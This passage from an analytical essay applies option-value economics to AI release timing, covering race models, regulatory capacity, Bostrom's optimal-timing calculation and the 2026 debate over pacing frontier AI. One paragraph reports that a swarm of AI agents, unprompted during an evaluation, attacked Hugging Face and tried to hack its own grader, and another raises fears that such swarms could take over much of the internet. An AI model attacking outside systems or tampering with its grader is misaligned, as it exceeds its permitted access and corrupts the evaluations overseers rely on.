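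### Building the power to act

Winter and Bullock propose their own strategy, radical optionality, to avoid choosing between early regulation and inaction. Governments would impose few restrictions now but prepare to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They would test models themselves, hire many more experts, protect employees who disclose dangers, help companies guard against theft, and require companies to report on their models. Winter and Bullock assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, that some government oversight will be inevitable, and that the capacity to provide it takes years to build.

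If those assumptions are right, building capacity looks like Narain and colleagues' flexible plant, an early investment that widens later choices. Unlike a moratorium, it hardly delays anything, so benign models still bring their benefits in the meantime. But it doesn't stop an irreversible release that happens before the government is ready. In the example, a government that spends the first period building capacity while developers publish the model's weights gets 4 minus the cost, and can use the capacity only for later models.

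Winter and Bullock want governments to spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital", and suggest that a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the cost a thousand times over. Taken literally, this requires success to be worth 20,000 times the cost. For a $50 million programme that is $1 trillion, which seems possible if AI is as important as they suppose. For a $50 billion programme it is $1,000 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. The first evaluators a government hires may be extremely valuable, but the ten-thousandth may be worth much less.

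Governments are also shorter of AI experts than of money. Private companies can pay these experts many times what governments do, and Winter and Bullock acknowledge that higher budgets would not be enough without faster hiring and new kinds of contract. They consider even the UK's AI Security Institute far underfunded, though it gets roughly ten times as much as its US counterpart. But some of the experts a government recruits would otherwise have worked on safety inside AI companies, so part of what the government gains, those companies' safety work loses. Political capital is scarce too, since a legislature that passes few laws has to choose among them. Winter and Bullock also suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency, which would be a much cheaper way to keep some expertise available.

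The other doubtful assumption is that a government will use its capacity in time. Suppose that without the capacity, the government would allow the model in the example to be released at once, which is worth 4. With the capacity, there is a probability u that it waits for the evidence and follows it, which is worth 8, and a probability m that it overreacts and bans the model for good, which is worth 0. Otherwise it allows immediate release, as before. The capacity is then worth 4(u − m). If it costs 1, u must exceed m by more than 25 percentage points for the capacity to be worth having.

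Winter and Bullock take the risk of misuse seriously, and rely on elected bodies to supervise the regulators. They also argue that an unprepared government may overreact anyway once it is frightened. If so, capacity could reduce the chance of a needless ban, and the formula understates the value of capacity. This is plausible for staff and testing facilities, which mainly help a government make informed decisions, and less plausible for new powers to stop a release.

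This is presumably why most of their proposals concern information. They don't propose wider emergency powers, because a government could use these against companies it dislikes. This choice keeps m low but probably also lowers u. A government with excellent evidence that a model was dangerous might still need a new statute to act on it, and Winter and Bullock show how rarely Congress passes one.

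Recognising when to act may also be difficult. When Bullock (2026) published a shorter version of the argument in the newsletter AI Frontiers, one reader replied that many harms will come from large numbers of small automated decisions, such as a loan priced 0.4 per cent too high, none of which is worth a lawsuit. Another reader said that a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026 ended the independence of the Federal Trade Commission and so made it harder to build an expert staff there. These are only readers' comments, but the first describes a real gap, because reporting rules and safety tests are better suited to finding a dangerous model than to noticing a slow change across millions of decisions.

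Governments can make timely action more likely by deciding on it beforehand. Winter and Bullock recommend if–then commitments, rules that restrict companies only once a specified trigger occurs. Officials then don't have to win a political argument during a crisis. The trigger must still fit the danger when the danger arises. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator with the power to change which models were covered could have responded much faster than a legislature, although Winter and Bullock accept that such a regulator is less accountable to voters.

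## What rivals do to the value of waiting

A developer that holds back a model can lose the chance to release it, because a rival may publish a similar one first. Economists call this pre-emption. It makes the option to wait less valuable, so a firm may commit well before the standard investment rule would recommend. But the customers one developer loses often go to another, so waiting can be worth much less to a firm or a country than to the world.

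### When being overtaken is a loss to society

In the release example, waiting to learn the truth is worth 8 and releasing now is worth 4. Suppose that a rival publishes an untested model during the wait with probability r, and that whichever model comes out first takes the whole market. If the rival's release is worth −2 to society, waiting is worth

8(1 − r) − 2r = 8 − 10r

and is better than releasing now if r is below 0.4. If the rival's release is worth 4, the same as the developer's own immediate release, waiting is worth 8 − 4r. This is never less than 4, so society loses nothing by the developer's patience even if the rival is certain to go first.

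The risk of being overtaken is therefore a reason to hurry only if the rival's release would be worse than one's own. But it doesn't have to be much worse. A rival's model with a 27.5 per cent chance of being harmful, instead of 20 per cent, is already worth −2.

| Chance that the rival's model is harmful | Value of the rival's release | Waiting is better for society if r is below |
|---|---|---|
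| 20% | 4 | 100% |
| 25% | 0 | 50% |
| 27.5% | −2 | 40% |
| 35% | −8 | 25% |
| 50% | −20 | 14% |

Most developers probably believe their own models are safer than their rivals'. They can't all be right, and a developer that overestimates the difference will release too early.

For a rival to justify releasing early, the early release must also prevent the rival's release. If the rival would publish its model anyway, and the effects of the two models add up, the rival's release lowers the value of releasing now and of waiting by the same amount, so waiting is still better by 4. This seems the more likely case for open weights, since publishing one set of weights doesn't stop anyone from publishing another.

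### One firm, one country and the world

A firm that gets nothing when a rival releases first values waiting at 8 − 8r, even if the rival's release is as good for society as its own, so it will release at once if r is above 50 per cent. If r is 70 per cent, waiting is worth 2.4 to the firm but 5.2 to society.

A government can count the benefits that go to any company in its country, so it has less reason than the firm to worry about a domestic rival. But a country that gained nothing from a foreign rival's release would have the same 50 per cent limit as the firm, however much the release benefited everyone else.

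In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development or delay releases when its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi 2026) recounts that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept going. In the example, his claim means that r is close to 1, so society gains almost nothing from waiting. When r is lower, waiting can still help society a good deal while hurting the firm that waits.

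Rivals can also make waiting more attractive. If a harm becomes known only through use, a firm that lets a rival release first can learn from the rival's customers. If this is the only way to learn the truth and the firm can still enter the market afterwards, waiting is worth 2 + 6r to the firm, which is better than releasing now if r is above one-third. Every firm may then wait for another to release first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead firms to release too early or wait too long, and that premature release becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike.

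### Tan's race to deploy

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses a race between two risk-neutral countries to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The formulas below come from the revised version of May 2026. The leader is the country that deploys first, at a cost of I. With probability π its AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intended, and brings a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise the AI causes a catastrophe that costs each country D. The expected payoffs are:

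- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

In Tan's model, a country deploys once leading is worth more than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs and cancels out, so the country deploys if

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

But the leader expects to gain overall only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because countries in it deploy even though they expect to lose as a result. If I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 100 and the winner takes everything, the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5. Raising D to 200 moves only the upper end, to 62.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which deployment is a mistake, without delaying deployment.

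The pressure to deploy is stronger if each country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If a country puts its own π at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, leading is worth an extra 0.1 × D to it. With D at 100, this is 10, enough to offset the whole downside of deploying, so the country would deploy for any positive prize. As in the release example, the country hurries because it expects the rival's release to be worse.

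### Which assumptions drive Tan's result

Tan compares leading with following, but leaves out the possibility that both countries wait. Suppose V is 30, inside the suicide region for a D of 100. Leading is worth 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 and following is worth −20, so a country that must do one or the other will lead. But if neither country deploys, each gets 0, so a country that trusted its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too.

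Let r be the chance that the rival deploys while the country waits. If D is 100, waiting is worth −20r, so the country should deploy only if r is above 30 per cent.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each country (D) | Value of leading | Value of following | Deploying is better if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | −10 | 0% |
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 30% |
| 200 | −26 | −40 | 65% |
| 1,000 | −186 | −200 | 93% |

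A larger potential catastrophe does deter deployment here, because a country has to be surer that its rival will go ahead. D drops out only when r is 1. Tan defends the assumption that r is 1 on the grounds that the race is already under way, so each country should expect the other to accelerate. A 2025 RAND Corporation study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon examines the choice before a race begins and finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan may be right about the present race, but r still has to be estimated, and diplomacy can change it.

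Tan also assumes that the game ends with the first deployment, so the world faces the risk only once, whoever leads. If the follower later deployed its own AI, with a separate 20 per cent risk, the total risk would be 36 per cent. The follower could then remove 16 percentage points of risk by staying out, and D would no longer cancel out.

Tan models V with the same random process as the standard investment rule, but volatility affects neither threshold. Tan doesn't calculate the value of the option to wait, leaving that to later research. The result therefore concerns a choice between two payoffs at one moment and doesn't show that competition destroys the value of learning. Tan notes that in an earlier model by Helen Weeds, enough uncertainty can lead two rival firms to delay together.

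These assumptions matter for Tan's prediction that a "warning shot", a disaster that people survive, would not stop the race. Tan reasons that such a disaster would raise only the estimate of D, which cancels out, and might even lead a country that thinks its rival is more dangerous to speed up. But if r is below 1, a higher D strengthens the case for waiting. A disaster could also persuade both countries that alignment is less likely to succeed. Even by Tan's formula, a fall in π from 0.8 to 0.4 would raise the prize needed for deployment from 12.5 to 25. Tan does accept that a severe enough disaster could lead governments to change the payoffs.

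### Liability and sharing the prize

One of Tan's two proposals is private liability, where a developer deposits money before deployment and can lose it. Tan calculates that a deposit of 2D would make the leader wait until deployment was worthwhile for both countries together, because each would lose D in a catastrophe. If D is 100, the deposit is 200 and the leader waits for a prize of at least 62.5. Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still discourage deployment somewhat, and the rule could be useful for disasters that people survive.

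Under Tan's proposal, developers would forfeit the deposit if they deployed without a safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. But the formula assumes that they lose it only if the AI is misaligned, which has a probability of 20 per cent here. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 2(1 − π)D, or 40, would have the same effect as 200. The smaller deposit would make the proposal more practical, provided that someone can certify the systems reliably.

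The other remedy is a windfall clause, an agreement to share exceptional profits from AI. The follower's share would have to be at least

S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

which is 40 per cent in the example and approaches half as D grows. Sharing the prize directly weakens the reason to go first. The difficulty is that Tan expects the winner to dominate its rival completely, and a country with that much power could break its promise. A windfall clause is easier to enforce between companies under the same government.

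### Models in which danger causes restraint

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that can respond to each other. Each keeps improving its technology until it stops for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. A firm prefers to continue while the percentage increase in its future profits exceeds the chance of disaster. For example, it would continue for another month if this raised its future profits by 3 per cent and carried a 2 per cent risk of disaster. If the risk were 4 per cent, it would prefer to stop, provided its rival stopped too.

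If two firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes beyond the point where the risk exceeds the gain, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. Competition can still push the technology further than a monopolist would take it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can also slow down, pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety. When the danger is low, only racing is stable, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone. At intermediate levels of danger both racing and pacing are stable, and at high levels only pacing is. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing. These results are nearly the opposite of Tan's conclusion, mainly because a firm's restraint in this model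 can affect what its rival does next.

Greater danger may still not stop firms from racing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain so that they can work on safety. Qi similarly finds that extra competitors bring releases forward. Limiting competitors this way would conflict with ordinary competition law, and the surviving firms would have an interest in exaggerating the danger.

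### Can a mandatory delay make AI less safe?

Qi analyses two firms whose models become better and safer the longer they develop them. The first to release gets the larger share of the market, so both release too early. In the numerical example, where the first firm gets 70 per cent of the market, they release at time 0.38, when their models have reached 32 per cent of the highest possible quality, while the best time for society would be 2.64.

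Suppose a regulator requires a waiting period between submission and release, and forbids changes to the model during it. Qi concludes that firms would submit their models earlier by the length of the wait, so the release date would stay the same but the models would be worse. With a wait of 0.19, quality would fall to about 17 per cent.

This does not follow from the payoffs in Qi's model. A wait that applies to both firms postpones the profits from leading and from following equally, so discounting reduces both in the same proportion and the time at which leading becomes the better choice doesn't change. Both firms would still submit at 0.38 and release the same models at 0.57. Society would get the benefits later, but researchers could use the time to test the models.

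A delay could backfire if it applied to only one side. A firm that wanted to launch before an unregulated foreign rival, and knew the rival's launch date, would have to submit its model earlier and so spend less time developing it. Regulators can reduce this danger by letting firms improve safety during the review. Qi agrees that a delay would then raise quality, but prefers a minimum quality standard, which lets firms take as long as they need to meet it.

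### Agreements and verification

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Even an imperfect agreement restores some of the value of waiting by lowering r. For the firm that gets nothing if a rival goes first, cutting r from 70 to 30 per cent raises the value of waiting from 2.4 to 5.6. The firm would then wait, gaining 1.6 over releasing at once.

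A common rule may also achieve far more than one company's restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) uses a calibrated model of three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, it would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. If only one company slowed to the agreed pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario rather than data, so the direction of these results is more useful than their size.

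In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a pause between two countries. Cooperation can last if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a country that cheated later could advance faster and leave the other less time to respond. In an illustrative case, cooperation can last almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The calculation leaves out the security risk of letting a rival inspect one's data centres, which could be the larger obstacle.

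Better information can also do harm. Tan expects verification to calm a race while both sides are far from deployment, but to cause a sprint near the end, when a country that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system first. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection can make each firm wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, although even faster detection removes this problem. Both firms may race until disaster if detection is very slow, or at any speed of detection if they have too little trust in each other's good sense. Hidden progress also makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. On balance, these models support verification, but it has to be fast and cover work inside the companies as well as public releases.

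Governments have not yet built such a system. On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it includes no penalties or limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The audits may reduce the risk from each model, but the accord gives a company little reason to expect its rivals to wait. Days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down cooperation with China despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

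Countries that refuse a moratorium now may later accept one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium if the costs of winning exceed the benefits, as they can in its model. Until then, a binding agreement among American companies could remove much of the pressure they put on one another, but foreign developers could still overtake them. How long the companies could wait would therefore depend partly on how far behind those developers were.

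## How long to wait before deploying very advanced AI

Even a developer with no rivals would eventually have to stop waiting. People may delay a system to learn how dangerous it is or to give researchers time to make it safer, but only the learning produces quasi-option value.

In the release example, suppose that safety work during the first period would repair half of all harmful models, but nobody could tell whether a given model was harmful. The chance of harm would fall from 20 to 10 per cent, and releasing late would be worth 6. Releasing now is worth 4, so the developer should wait even though it will learn nothing. Safety work alone would justify the delay if it brought the chance of harm below 15 per cent. If the developer also learned before release whether its model was harmful, waiting would be worth 9. Learning would then add only 3, compared with 6 without repairs, because the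 model would be less likely to be harmful.

### A rule for when to stop

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites a very simple timing model that Binder published in 2021. People can launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, whenever they like. A launch at time t kills everyone with probability p(t), which falls as safety research advances. Until then, people face a background hazard of m per year from other causes. If all that matters is reaching a successful launch alive, the aim is to maximise

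e^(−mt) × [1 − p(t)]

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Setting the derivative to zero gives

−p′(t) / [1 − p(t)] = m

The left side is the percentage rate at which delay improves the chance of a successful launch. People should keep waiting while this rate is above m and launch when it falls to m. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a constant continuous rate r, they should launch when the risk reaches m/(m + r).

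Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year, and that background mortality is 2.5 per cent a year, or an average of 40 more years of life. The launch should then come when the risk reaches 4.8 per cent, after about 2.9 years.

| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Chance of living until launch | Chance of living through a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
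| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 97.5% | 85.7% |
| 2.9 | 4.8% | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 77.9% | 77.8% |

Missing the optimal launch date by a year or two makes little difference, but waiting ten years is worse than launching immediately. The calculation leaves out the value of life before the launch, which is reasonable only if life afterwards is far longer or better. Bostrom's version includes that value and still gives an optimal wait of about 2.9 years.

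How long to wait depends heavily on which background risk people count. The 2.5 per cent figure is one person's chance of dying in a year. Someone who cared only about human extinction, and put its background risk at 0.1 per cent a year, would wait 9.2 years and launch at a risk of 0.2 per cent.

The analysis so far assumes that nobody learns anything about the risk, so all the gain from waiting comes from safety progress. Suppose the initial risk is either zero or 40 per cent, with equal odds. If a test revealed today which it was, people would launch a safe system at once and wait about 4.3 years to launch a dangerous one. The test would raise their chance of living through a successful launch from 88.6 to 92.8 per cent. If the result came later, it would be worth waiting up to about 3.5 years for it, only seven months longer than people would wait without a test.

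### Bostrom's estimates for people alive today

Bostrom, a philosopher best known for work on the risk of human extinction, considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive today will die without a medical breakthrough.

Bostrom calculates that launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone were below 97 per cent. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that success would keep their mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, giving them about 1,400 years. A launch with risk x therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

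The 97 per cent figure compares launching now with never launching, so it has the same limitation as the NPV rule. Suppose the risk is 80 per cent but safety research halves it every year. By Bostrom's formula, launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 280 years, well above the 40 years from never launching. Waiting 4.6 years before launching gives about 1,210 years.

Bostrom therefore calculates how long people should wait. The table shows the results when every year of life counts equally.

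| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years in the top right-hand corner, but its own formula gives 31.4.)

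Fast progress on safety shortens the wait because risk soon falls far enough to launch. Very slow progress can also shorten it, because waiting achieves little. The risk at which people should launch doesn't depend on the initial risk. If risk falls by half each year, they should launch at about 3 per cent. If it falls by 1 per cent a year, they should launch at any risk below 69 per cent, because more of them would die while waiting than the extra safety would save.

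When safety research progresses slowly, the best wait also depends on how people value the future. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, discounting future years at 3 per cent lengthens the wait from nothing to 29 years. If life after success is also twice as good, people should again launch at once, and if extra years matter less to those who already have many, they should wait 4.4 years. When the risk halves each year, the same changes keep the wait between 3.2 and 3.9 years. If safety research is fairly fast, its speed therefore matters more than any of these assumptions about value.

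Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", building AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to be most productive just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In one scenario, risk falls at 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years, at 25 per cent for another year, at 5 per cent for five years and at 2 per cent after that. The best pause is 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent. Both pauses end when the assumed rate of progress drops, so the advice to pause briefly depends on the guess that rapid progress will be brief.

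The advice to hurry also depends on that burst. If AGI would normally take five years and the starting risk is 20 per cent, the best choice in one version of the model is to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launch, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. This assumes that AGI does no harm before launch and that the people who hurried to build it will then pause.

Bostrom models learning separately, by adding tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. People then need a plan that responds to the results instead of a fixed launch date. In the paper's eight scenarios, the tests raise expected utility by 0.06 to 3.6 per cent. They lengthen the average wait in some scenarios and shorten it in others by clearing safe systems early. The gains are small partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. His case for a pause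 therefore rests mainly on safety progress, and quasi-option value adds little.

### Whose lives count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He would also require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence, and finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He accuses the paper of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which readers take away a case for speed while Bostrom can retreat to saying that he only worked out what one moral view implies.

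Jan Kulveit made similar objections in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and Bostrom replied that he would not defend the focus on existing people as the correct view, all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view and is worth analysing by itself. He also pointed out that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He argued that one can study the trade-offs without settling who should decide. In reply to another reader, he said it would be highly misleading to call a 97 per cent risk "acceptable", since the figure shows only what raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions.

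These are fair replies to the charge that Bostrom recommends a 97 per cent gamble. But even a little concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. One commenter took the case where risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, and found that the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years if people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. By Bostrom's formula, the longer wait cuts the risk at launch from about 19 to about 6 per cent and still leaves people with a life expectancy of more than 1,000 years. Someone who counted only extinction, with a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, would wait 29 years.

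Another commenter, Habryka, argued that the same reasoning would have justified every earlier generation in gambling everything on a slim hope of immortality. He thought the moral assumption determined the answer before any calculation. That is largely true of the 97 per cent figure but less true of the delay tables, because if risk halves every year, even someone who counts only existing people should usually wait.

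Other readers questioned the 1,400-year figure. Medical research might extend life without superintelligence, and Bostrom agreed that this would justify a longer wait. The benefits might also go to only a few people. If one person in twenty gained 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40 years, the average would be 108 years and the 97 per cent limit would fall to 63 per cent.

### When nobody knows how fast safety research works

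All these waits depend on how quickly research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines what a regulator can promise without knowing that rate. In Li Gan's model, the regulator wants to keep two promises. The first is that the monthly hazard of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, will not exceed a set ceiling. The second is that no advance in capability will come more than a year later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake.

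The monthly hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the best model, and speed is how fast F is rising. The first term is the danger of having a model that capable, and the second is the danger of advancing to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and raising S by about 0.69 halves the hazard.

At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The deadline is 30 months. Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes 17.2 months. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as in Gan's main estimate, the task would take more than 30 months, and no policy could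 meet both the deadline and the ceiling.

Gan then describes a policy that comes close to this limit. For the first year, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't improve its models. It then follows the original development schedule, a year late. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the developer can put the rest into safety. This keeps both promises if research is at least 69 per cent as productive as the main estimate. At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed under the main estimate.

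Under this policy, customers go without the services for two and a half years and lose 13 per cent of their value over five years. If the regulator knew that the main estimate was right, 7.5 months of initial safety research would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 per cent. Evidence about how well safety research is working is therefore valuable even without new information about the danger.

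The figures are much less certain than they look. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supplied the 18 months, the 75 per cent risk, the number of leading companies and the year of permissible delay, all of which are judgments. It also judged that a regime of outside safety assessments would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and uses it to infer how productive research is, with a month of ordinary safety work removing 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. The assumptions about how computing power grows and is divided are illustrative. A regulator therefore cannot check whether the productivity of real research reaches 69 per cent of the main estimate.

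Other estimates of the risk are much lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. A lower risk leaves the productivity thresholds unchanged, but only because the ceiling falls in proportion.

If ordinary safety work really removed 8.3 per cent of the hazard each month, and the risk started at 75 per cent, the optimal delay under the mortality-based rule would be more than three years. In Gan's scenario, the rival limits the delay to one year. An agreement with that rival could therefore be worth more than any improvement in the risk estimates.

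### The dispute over pacing

In their July 2026 statement, employees asked for the tools for a slowdown to be developed. This is an option in the economic sense, because developing the tools sacrifices little compared with slowing down and leaves open when to slow down. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less to copy or steal.

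Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had, without being asked, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. The July attack happened during an evaluation, which weakens the assumption that a powerful system does no harm before its launch.

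Amodei thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the criticism of the race but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Amodei's company was winning.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's choices affect the risk. If the chance were fixed, waiting could reveal it but not reduce it. Amodei's argument for more time therefore rests mostly on the safety progress that could be made in that time.

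The essay proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version itself, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how long each measure would delay very capable AI. The table applies those delays to the earlier example, where risk starts at 20 per cent and falls at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year.

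| Measure | Resulting delay | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one training run by six weeks | 2–3 days | 19.9% |
| 14-day waiting period | about 4 weeks | 19.2% |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 3.5–5 months | 16–17% |
| The extra time Amodei hoped for in September | 1–2 years | 7–12% |
| A longer slowdown | 6 years | 1% |

The estimates of delay are very uncertain, and the rate of safety progress is invented. Even so, the proposed law would provide only a fraction of the time Amodei said was needed, unless regulators extended the waiting period, as his proposal would allow. A waiting period could still help researchers learn, since they could examine each model before it influenced the next.

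Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, believes making the risk very small would take many years. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the US negotiates a slowdown with China, and to resume slowly if the talks fail. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Much of the disagreement is about how fast safety research reduces the risk. In the example, reducing the risk from 20 to 1 per cent takes six years if it falls at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year, but 30 years at 10 per cent.

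Opponents of a pause worry about what happens when it ends. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. He finds pacing more promising because the speed can change with circumstances, but says nobody has worked out what it would mean in practice. Bostrom argues that a pause could leave the world worse off if chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, because AI could then advance explosively once the pause ends. Careless developers might also take the lead.

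The timing rule shows how much harm a pause can do before it becomes a mistake. In the example, waiting 2.9 years lowers the risk at launch to 4.8 per cent. If harm from the pause pushed that risk above 14 per cent, launching at the start would have been better. A pause can therefore do some harm and still be worthwhile, but not if a careless rival is likely to be in charge when it ends.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a way to limit that danger. One company would stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if others didn't follow. The company could still restart, and its pause would show whether rivals were willing to stop, which nobody can learn while it keeps racing. Irving concedes that companies rarely act on evidence as ambiguous as a rival's response. Bostrom also considers it relatively attractive for a leading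 developer to use its lead for safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, though he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

### What people learned after the 2023 letter

Although a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, developers kept training stronger systems, and much of what people have since learned about dangerous AI came from those systems. Six months of research on GPT-4 could have revealed little about how a swarm of agents behaves because, as Amodei points out, models at that time could not yet act coherently as agents.

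A pause might still have allowed some safety progress. Bostrom assumes that risk falls by 5 to 10 per cent a year before AGI exists. At that rate, six months would have reduced a 20 per cent risk by between half a percentage point and one point, while existing people would have lost about one point to background deaths. For them, the gain would at best have matched the loss. For someone concerned only with extinction, the pause would have been worthwhile even at the slower rate, unless it made a later pause harder to obtain. Bostrom warns that this could happen, because people who decide that one pause was pointless may refuse the next.

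By contrast, if the first months after AGI are as productive as he supposes, a pause of less than four months at that point would cut the risk from 20 to 14 per cent. Current models fall somewhere between these cases, because they are not AGI but already show some of the faults that researchers need to study. This makes a pause in 2026 much easier to defend than one in 2023.

The risk from superintelligence is estimated at 75 per cent in the AI Futures Project's scenario and 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of researchers. These estimates imply very different waits before deployment. Three years of stronger models have not brought them together, so another six months probably won't either.
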